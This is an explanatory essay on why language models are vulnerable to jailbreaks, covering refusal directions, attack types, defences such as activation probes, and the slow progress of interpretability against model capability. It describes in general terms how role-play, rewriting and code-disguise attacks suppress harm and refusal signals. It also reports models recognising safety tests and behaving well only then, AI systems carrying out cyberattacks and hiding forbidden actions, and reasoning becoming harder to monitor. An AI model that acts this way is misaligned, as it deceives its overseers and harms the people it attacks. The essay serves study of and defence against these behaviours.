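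GPT-4 was more easily misled than GPT-3.5 by hostile system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. *DecodingTrust* suggests that this was because GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely. Also in 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that automatically generated inputs could defeat the safety training of chat models.

### Four explanations

Researchers had been arguing about fragile networks for years before GPT-4, mostly using image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) blamed the nearly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights $w_i$, and an attacker shifts each input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then rises by

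$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert w_i \rvert$$

With 1,000 inputs, weights of 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the rise is 1, although no single input contributes more than 0.001.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial fragility to the data. They argued that networks learn patterns that help predict the right label, but that people do not notice these patterns and small changes can reverse them. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled the images with those wrong classes, and trained a new network on them. The new network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained information useful for classifying ordinary images.

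The third explanation is interference between features in superposition. An attacker can change many features that are irrelevant to the right answer but whose directions overlap slightly with that of a relevant feature.

The last explanation applies only to refusal. A model learns to read many languages, styles and formats from its training text, but the requests developers use to train it to refuse cover a much narrower range. It may therefore be able to read a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

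| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Linearity | Fragility grows with the number of inputs that an attacker can change |
| Non-robust patterns in the data | Attacks transfer between models trained on similar data, because these models learn the same patterns |
| Interference | Attacks follow the overlaps between features, and a model that packs fewer features into each dimension is more robust |
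| Partial safety training | Refusal fails on unusual forms of request, and training on those forms repairs it for them |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and some of their predictions overlap. For example, interference also predicts that attacks transfer between models, if similar data leads models to arrange their features in similar ways. The first three explanations fit images more naturally than text, since an attacker can change every pixel slightly but can only replace whole tokens. But replacing a token changes every number in its embedding, so many features may shift at once.

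### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a feature in superposition is absent, and its direction has an overlap (a dot product) of 0.1 with each of fifty others. An attacker shifts each of those fifty by 0.1, always in the direction that raises the reading of the absent feature. The interference adds up to

$$50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

If the feature has a strength of 1 when it is present, the reading is now halfway to that value, although each of the fifty contributed only 0.01 and the feature itself has not changed.

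Ordinary inputs rarely push all fifty shifts in the same direction. If the shifts had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the typical result would be about $\sqrt{50} \times 0.01$, or 0.07. A network that ignored all readings below 0.2 would avoid nearly all accidental interference, but the attacker's 0.5 would still get through. Training on ordinary text does little to protect the network against a combination that such text almost never produces.

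### Testing the link with superposition

In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how far superposition could explain the fragility of real networks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial fragility in both directions. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. The researchers first varied the amount of superposition in 30 networks by changing the sparsity of the data, and found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. They then trained networks on attacked inputs to make them robust, and found that these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one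 comparison, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network, the image classifier ResNet18, is less direct. Nobody can set the amount of superposition in such a network, so they could test only whether training for robustness reduces it. They used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for superposition, and found that autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the robust versions more accurately. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. However, training for robustness might simplify the activations in some other way, and an autoencoder's error is an uncertain measure of how many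 features a network has.

The most precise test came from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In a linear toy classifier, they could calculate the best attack directly from the overlaps. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the true class and the attacker's chosen class, the best small change to the input is

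$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Attacks found by an ordinary search closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that superposition was unnecessary, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

Stevinson and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. The share rose to 33% when some inputs tended to occur in pairs, and to 98% when correlations across all the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Attacks on Alpaca may have worked on GPT-4 for the same reason, since both had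 learned from human text, but Ilyas and colleagues' explanation would equally predict this transfer.

In image classifiers that represented ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded, so interference in the final layer cannot be the only cause of fragility. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary.

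None of these experiments used a language model. Interference can explain fragility only in parts of a network where features overlap, and researchers disagree about whether they overlap in MLP neurons. If Cammarata is right that each neuron represents a single feature, such interference is more likely in the residual stream.

### One direction for refusal

Work on refusal started instead with what happens inside a chat model when it declines a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, each had a single direction in the residual stream that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the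 grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They also tested how hostile text affects this direction, using a small Qwen model and 128 harmful requests. Adding one piece of hostile text to the requests reduced the direction's activity to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the added text.

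This mechanism is plausible, and the random text is a good control. But the researchers tested only one hostile text on one model, and they acknowledge that they do not know what the direction represents. It could represent a decision to refuse, or the harm or danger that would normally lead to refusal. The distinction matters for explaining attacks, because a model that no longer recognises a request as harmful fails differently from one that recognises the harm and answers anyway. Later researchers also found several independent directions that affect refusal, according to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026).

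### Recognising harm without refusing

In 2025 Zhao and colleagues reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. Harmfulness is clearest at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request. To separate the two, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". When the models responded to requests normally, steering along either direction made them refuse. Some attacks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place.

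Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how attacks affect recognition of harm and refusal. They looked for autoencoder features that influence refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B across seven categories of harm. They treated features that mattered in every category as refusal features, and the rest as features for particular harms. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. Recognition of harm therefore seems to contribute to refusal.

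The researchers then compared disguised harmful requests with explicit versions of the same requests. The table shows how much the disguise reduced each kind of activity.

| Model and outcome | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, attack succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, attack failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, attack succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, attack failed | 10% | 5% |

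In both models, successful attacks differed from failed ones mainly in how much they reduced the activation of the refusal features. Activation of the harm features also fell in Gemma but hardly changed in Llama, so the same kind of disguise may work in partly different ways in the two models. The labels may be wrong, since a feature that matters for every category of harm could represent harm in general instead of refusal.

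Another experiment by Yeo and colleagues supports the difference between the models. They trained two probes to separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to disguised requests that the models had answered. The probe that read all of a model's activations classed about 97% of these requests as harmful in Llama and 48% in Gemma. Yeo and colleagues counted these classifications against the probe because they wanted it to track refusal, which a probe limited to refusal features did much better. Llama's 97% would be useful for detecting attacks if the probe did not also flag harmless requests in similar disguises, but the test did not include any.

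By 2026 it was clear that attacks differ in which signal they suppress. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Type of successful attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | While the model writes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Suppressed | Both signals strong |
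| Rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Both signals strong |
| Disguise as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both signals moderate |

The last column suggests that a model can detect harm in what it is writing even if it did not detect it in the request. Chua and colleagues argue that this detection comes too late to change the answer. The row for rewriting is harder to explain, because if the refusal direction controls refusal, a model in which it is active should have refused. Either the direction matters less in these cases, or the measurement, taken at one late layer, picks up something that no longer affects the decision.

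### A refusal delayed by grammar

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of Texas also traced a refusal that came too late. The request was for instructions to make a weapon whose name was hidden in a word puzzle. Claude solved the puzzle, began to give instructions, and then refused at the start of its next sentence.

The attribution graph suggests that Claude complied because it had not understood the request when it solved the puzzle. Separate groups of features each supplied some of the letters, and nothing combined them into a representation of the weapon before Claude had written the word. Even then, two features related to harmful requests were only about 30% and 10% as active as they were on a direct request. Claude had not connected the weapon's name in its own answer with the user's request for instructions. When the researchers activated a feature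 for making the weapon at that point, Claude could refuse immediately.

A few words later, Claude had restated the request in its own words, and the features for making the weapon were strongly active. Claude still had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse. Once it had started to list materials, nearly every likely next word continued the list until the clause or sentence ended. At the full stop, features for the start of a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests to produce "However", which began the refusal.

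The researchers tested the role of the sentence boundary by switching off the "new sentence" features. With the attention patterns held fixed, Claude mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When the attention patterns could change, it kept complying. The boundary matters, but much of its effect runs through attention, which the graph leaves out. The graph also does not show why Claude didn't start refusing earlier. The account covers only one request, which only partly worked.

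*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a similar pull in small Qwen models when an attacker supplied the opening of the model's answer. The attacked prompts scored 0.91 to 0.98 on a harm probe, as high as prompts the model refused, but refusal fell to chance. Restoring the harm direction during the first half of the answer brought refusal back to 42%, compared with 6% when it was restored at double strength during the second half. An intervention aimed at the supplied opening also cut harmful content from 64% to 25% in a base model with no safety training. The pull is therefore probably a general tendency to continue text consistently, which safety training has to overcome.

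Anthropic's work on Claude also suggests how safety training might cover only some inputs. Features for particular dangers fed into more general features for harmful requests, which led to refusal. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that later training connects them to refusal. If so, an unusual request would get past refusal if it activated none of these connections, as happened with the puzzle until Claude restated the request.

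### Predicting new attacks

These accounts classify known attacks better than they predict new ones. They suggest that an attack will be hardest to detect from inside the model if it suppresses both recognition and refusal, but nobody can use them to calculate whether a new request will work. The formula for the best attack on a toy classifier does allow such predictions, but it requires knowing every feature's direction.

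Researchers also have not settled whether attacks share a mechanism. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction from one class of attacks and used it to make other classes less effective. This suggests that the mechanisms overlap, though the different patterns in *HARC* suggest that the overlap is only partial. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (November 2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, still described the mechanisms as "poorly understood".

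Researchers have continued to find new causes of this fragility. Willison (2026) describes work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, which found that models relied heavily on style to distinguish the user's text from their own reasoning. Rewording hostile passages to remove the expected style cut the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 10%, even though a reader would hardly notice the changes. No one would have expected this weakness from knowing about refusal directions or interference between features.

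Behavioural tests alone cannot explain why a model fails. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies requests written in code, points out that a low refusal rate has two possible causes, which need different remedies. The model may recognise the harm but not act on it, in which case developers should repair the link to refusal, or it may not recognise the harm, in which case they need more or better safety data. The researchers tried to identify the cause with a probe, but withdrew that part of the work because their evidence was only correlational.

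### Defences

Chua and colleagues based a defence on their explanation. They trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together in both the prompt and the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on one benchmark and rose slightly on another.

In the smaller model, the defence did little against requests disguised as code, whose success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. This failure is some of the best evidence for the explanation because it follows from the measured signals. The training strengthens a signal that already exists, and these requests produce very little of either signal. The defence did better in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, where it reduced their success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%. But the researchers did not test attackers who adapt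 to the defence, and someone able to retrain the model can undo it.

Testing a defence only against a fixed set of attacks can seriously overstate how well it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that two defences based on special prompts let through as few as 1% of such attacks, but more than 95% once attackers adapted to the defences.

Other defences read the model's activations without changing them. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a detector. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasive requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content.

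Anthropic has taken this approach furthest. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented separate models that screen conversations, and people spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe was nearly as robust as the separate classifiers. The probe and the classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining them was more robust than using either alone. The probe's success does little to show which explanation of attacks is right, because the probe can work whenever some signal of harm survives in the activations, regardless of why refusal failed.

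This defence seems the most likely to have held, though the evidence is the company's own claim. According to Willison, Anthropic maintained in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal way around the safeguards of its Mythos model. That month the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, because of a reported bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, said that the testers had asked the model to repair insecure code and then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. She thought the model had worked as intended, because people who defend computer systems make the same request every day. If she is right, a better detector of harm would not have helped, because the request itself does not show whether it comes from an attacker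 or a defender.

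## How the gap between interpretability and capability has moved

Anthropic's probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a model already in public use. In 2022, the best-known circuit came from GPT-2 small, which was more than three years old and about 1,500 times smaller than GPT-3. Since then, researchers have become able to study the internal activations of some of the largest models. They have made much less progress in explaining what those models compute, and the models have meanwhile become far more capable.

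### Measuring what models can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time $t$ that a person needs:

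$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $H$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. GPT-4's 50% horizon was 4 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 37 seconds.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work by itself. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

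*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, which is about 400 times GPT-4's.

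The ratio is rough, because METR had to add longer tasks to measure the newest models. Estimates for single models are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If an error of that size affected only one of the two horizons in the ratio, the rise since GPT-4 would still be more than 170-fold.

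A more serious limitation is that these tasks have answers a computer can check. METR's November report also included work that calls for judgement, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Interpretability research needs a good deal of such judgement, so the growth in time horizons may overstate how much AI can help with it.

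### Year by year

The table gives, for each year, large models for which researchers published a detailed internal study, and the time horizon of a leading model.

| Year | Model studied | What researchers explained | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters | How it chooses between two names | 36 seconds (GPT-3.5) |
| 2023 | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | How it finds the letter of an answer it has already selected | 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
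| 2024 | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, sizes undisclosed | Millions of features, but little of how the models compute with them | 4 minutes in March (Claude 3 Opus) |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Some of the steps behind individual answers | About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, size undisclosed, and Kimi K3, trillions of parameters | The general theme of many activations, and the main job of many neurons | Up to 27 hours |

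The 2024 figure is from early in the year, and the best models could do more by the end of it. By March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

Model size was the easier problem. Researchers traced part of Chinchilla's behaviour only eight months after the study of GPT-2 small. By mid-2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were training sparse autoencoders on their own production models, so the size gap had more or less closed for their staff. It has also narrowed for outsiders, because some very large models now have public weights. Cammarata reports that the neurons of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, look about as legible as those of Qwen3-32B.

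The third column has no such trend. The account of the circuit in GPT-2 small had gaps, but it is still one of the most complete for any behaviour in a language model. Later studies covered larger models and more kinds of behaviour, usually in less depth. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku explained only a minority of the prompts they tried, and the descriptions of activations in Claude Opus 4.6 were unreliable on details.

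In April 2026, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts that causally influence its output. The same year, Anthropic described a "workspace" in Claude, a set of internal representations whose content need not appear in what the model writes. Researchers had almost no findings of this kind about production models in 2023. But these findings do not explain how the model writes a program that would take a person a day, which is the kind of work that makes up a 27-hour horizon.

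### Why understanding has no such scale

METR can put GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on one scale because it has tasks with known answers and a common unit, the time a person needs to complete them. Researchers have no known answers for the computations inside a model trained in the ordinary way, so they cannot mark an explanation right or wrong as METR marks a program. They also disagree about the unit. Counting features does not work because the count depends on the size of the dictionary used to extract them, and counting explained behaviours would require a list of all the model's behaviours.

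OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, according to Cammarata, who started the project. This figure is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 2026 estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B, because the model, the tools, the unit and the definition of success all changed.

For a while, reconstruction error seemed a possible measure of progress in interpretability. A sparse autoencoder that reproduced a model's activations perfectly would have lost nothing, but it is much less clear what reducing a large error to a smaller one means. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that most papers reported the rise in a model's loss on a linear scale, which made the damage to its predictions look small. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction in loss takes more computation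 than the last. Measured this way, inserting one autoencoder typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's autoencoders, agreed and proposed also measuring whether people could state exactly when each feature becomes active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the field did not know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

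Some writers give overall percentages for how much of a model is understood. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, estimates that researchers currently understand less than 5% of a frontier model's computations, but it is unclear what total that percentage refers to. Blind audits, in which researchers look for a flaw that someone else planted in a model, come closest to a usable scale because their findings can be checked against the known flaw. However, they cover only planted flaws.

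### The claim that the problem was solved

Without an agreed measure, it was easy to make large claims about how well people understood these models. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", meaning the black-box nature of AI models, and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the passage in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. Both are critics of AI development, but the quotations they collected include admissions from the claim's own supporters.

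Andreessen Horowitz argued in written evidence to a House of Lords committee on large language models that open-source AI gives academics a laboratory free from the restrictions of commercial licences. The firm was right about this, since nearly everything outsiders know about the inside of language models comes from models with public weights, including the explanation of the repeated-word failure. But it was wrong to treat access as understanding. Anyone could download LLaMA in 2023 and read every parameter, but the parameters did not let researchers explain why it stated a particular falsehood.

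Researchers objected strongly to the statement. Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, said almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Gao said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum. When pressed, he acknowledged that it wasn't true. The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun (then head of AI research at Meta), the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack said he had not proofread it, and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

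The claim was false when the firm made it. The circuits and dictionaries that existed in 2023 covered narrow tasks or very small models, and the UK government described frontier models as black boxes in a discussion paper that October. The claim would still be false in December 2026, although its defenders would now have much better examples.

### What to aim for

The field's original aim was to reverse-engineer whole networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. According to testingthewaters, Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that this would explain current safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. Only a fairly complete account could anticipate problems in future models, because a partial one may leave out the part that matters.

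Cammarata thinks this aim is more realistic than it has seemed for years. If neurons are mostly legible, researchers can study the network itself and use AI agents to run experiments on a scale people could not manage. This argument depends on the disputed findings about clean neurons. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's methods apply to closed models with undisclosed architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

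Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more limited aim in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted a test, something like a medical scan, that would reliably find problems such as deception without explaining everything in the model. He thought the field could probably develop one in five to ten years, but that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he called for much more work on interpretability. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

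That deadline is now close, and the published blind audits fall well short of the goal. Even agents with natural language autoencoders usually missed the hidden objective when they didn't have the training data.

Google DeepMind's team gave up full reverse engineering as its main aim in 2025. In an interview with Wiblin that July, Nanda said he no longer saw a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Wiblin summed up Nanda's view by saying the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's new approach, which is to choose a concrete safety problem, find a task on current models that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

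Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a direction for this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

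This result shows that very partial understanding can be useful. It is less clear what the 8% measures, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty in such work is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test.

The team changed direction for several reasons. Most existing methods work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, in which large models use tools over many steps and write long chains of reasoning. The errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. Backup components also make interventions hard to interpret, as they did in GPT-2 small. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores, and thinks that testing autoencoders on practical tasks would have shown sooner how useful they were. It still regards reverse engineering as one bet among several,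 to be judged by the same practical results as the others.

Practical tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that flags a model only when it writes "I should lie now", which would do very well on some benchmarks but miss any lie the model had not announced.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the new approach, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. A third, who had deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

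It is probably too early to say who is right about curiosity, since both approaches have produced useful work. The team's complaint about reconstruction scores is harder to dismiss, because researchers improved those scores for a year without learning much about whether autoencoders explained anything.

### Doubts that it can catch up

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that researchers will achieve any of these aims in time. They support interpretability research, but guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be. Each generation of models is also much more complex than the last, so they find it hard to see the field catching up at its current pace.

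They compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers could have said what every number in the program meant, and what would happen if they changed it. By contrast, one of the most impressive results Yudkowsky had seen by December 2024 was a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. Its researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and the model wrongly chose 9.11. Some of the most active neurons had descriptions related to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 when they are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

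Yudkowsky applauded, but noted that such a mistake would have been trivial to find in a five-line program. Even a full explanation of this mistake would have brought people no closer to knowing how a language model holds a conversation.

The comparison with Deep Blue sets a very high standard. Doctors treat many diseases without knowing the role of every molecule, and someone who wants to catch a model sabotaging its work may not need to know what every number in it means. Yudkowsky and Soares make clear that the fractions are guesses. Larger models have also been easier to study than one might have feared, since probes, autoencoders and attribution graphs all worked to some extent on production models. But their point about pace is strong. If a method takes a year to develop, it is now likely to be used on models whose time horizon is about ten times longer than when the work began.

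### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it too had moved away from decomposing whole models. Lindsey writes that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science of how models think and generalise.

One reason was a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain it publicly. Such an investigation often depends on what the model was representing when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision, and the written record may not show either.

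Another reason is that models' written reasoning has become less informative. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch bad behaviour. This method is inexpensive and needs no access to activations, but it works best when a model has to write its steps down. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing the next token. For a longer problem, it can write an intermediate result and use that text as input to the next pass. The more a model can do within its layers, the fewer steps it needs to write down.

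Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A clean written record is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be, though neither finding shows that these models conceal anything. Even Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise safety tests without mentioning them.

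The gap between capability and interpretability matters more now because the strongest models can leave more of their reasoning out of the text they write. In 2023, people who could not explain a model's activations could still ask it to write out its reasoning, even if the reasons it gave were not always the real ones. Only methods that read activations have a chance of recovering reasoning that the model leaves out.

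The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, turns an activation from a middle layer into a list of words, using an average of how small changes at that layer affect what comes later. Very noisy measurements at some positions in the text distort this average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate map to each, and learns how to weight them. In practice, the weights mostly exclude clusters that give poor results. The new lens found the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than the old one, though Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

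Two of the best-known industrial teams have now given up full reverse engineering as their main goal, about a year apart. This is good evidence that they do not expect it to produce useful results soon, but weaker evidence that it is impossible, because Anthropic's team was also responding to urgent incidents. Its announcement came only weeks after Goodfire and some of Anthropic's own researchers reported that neurons were easier to interpret than almost anyone had thought.
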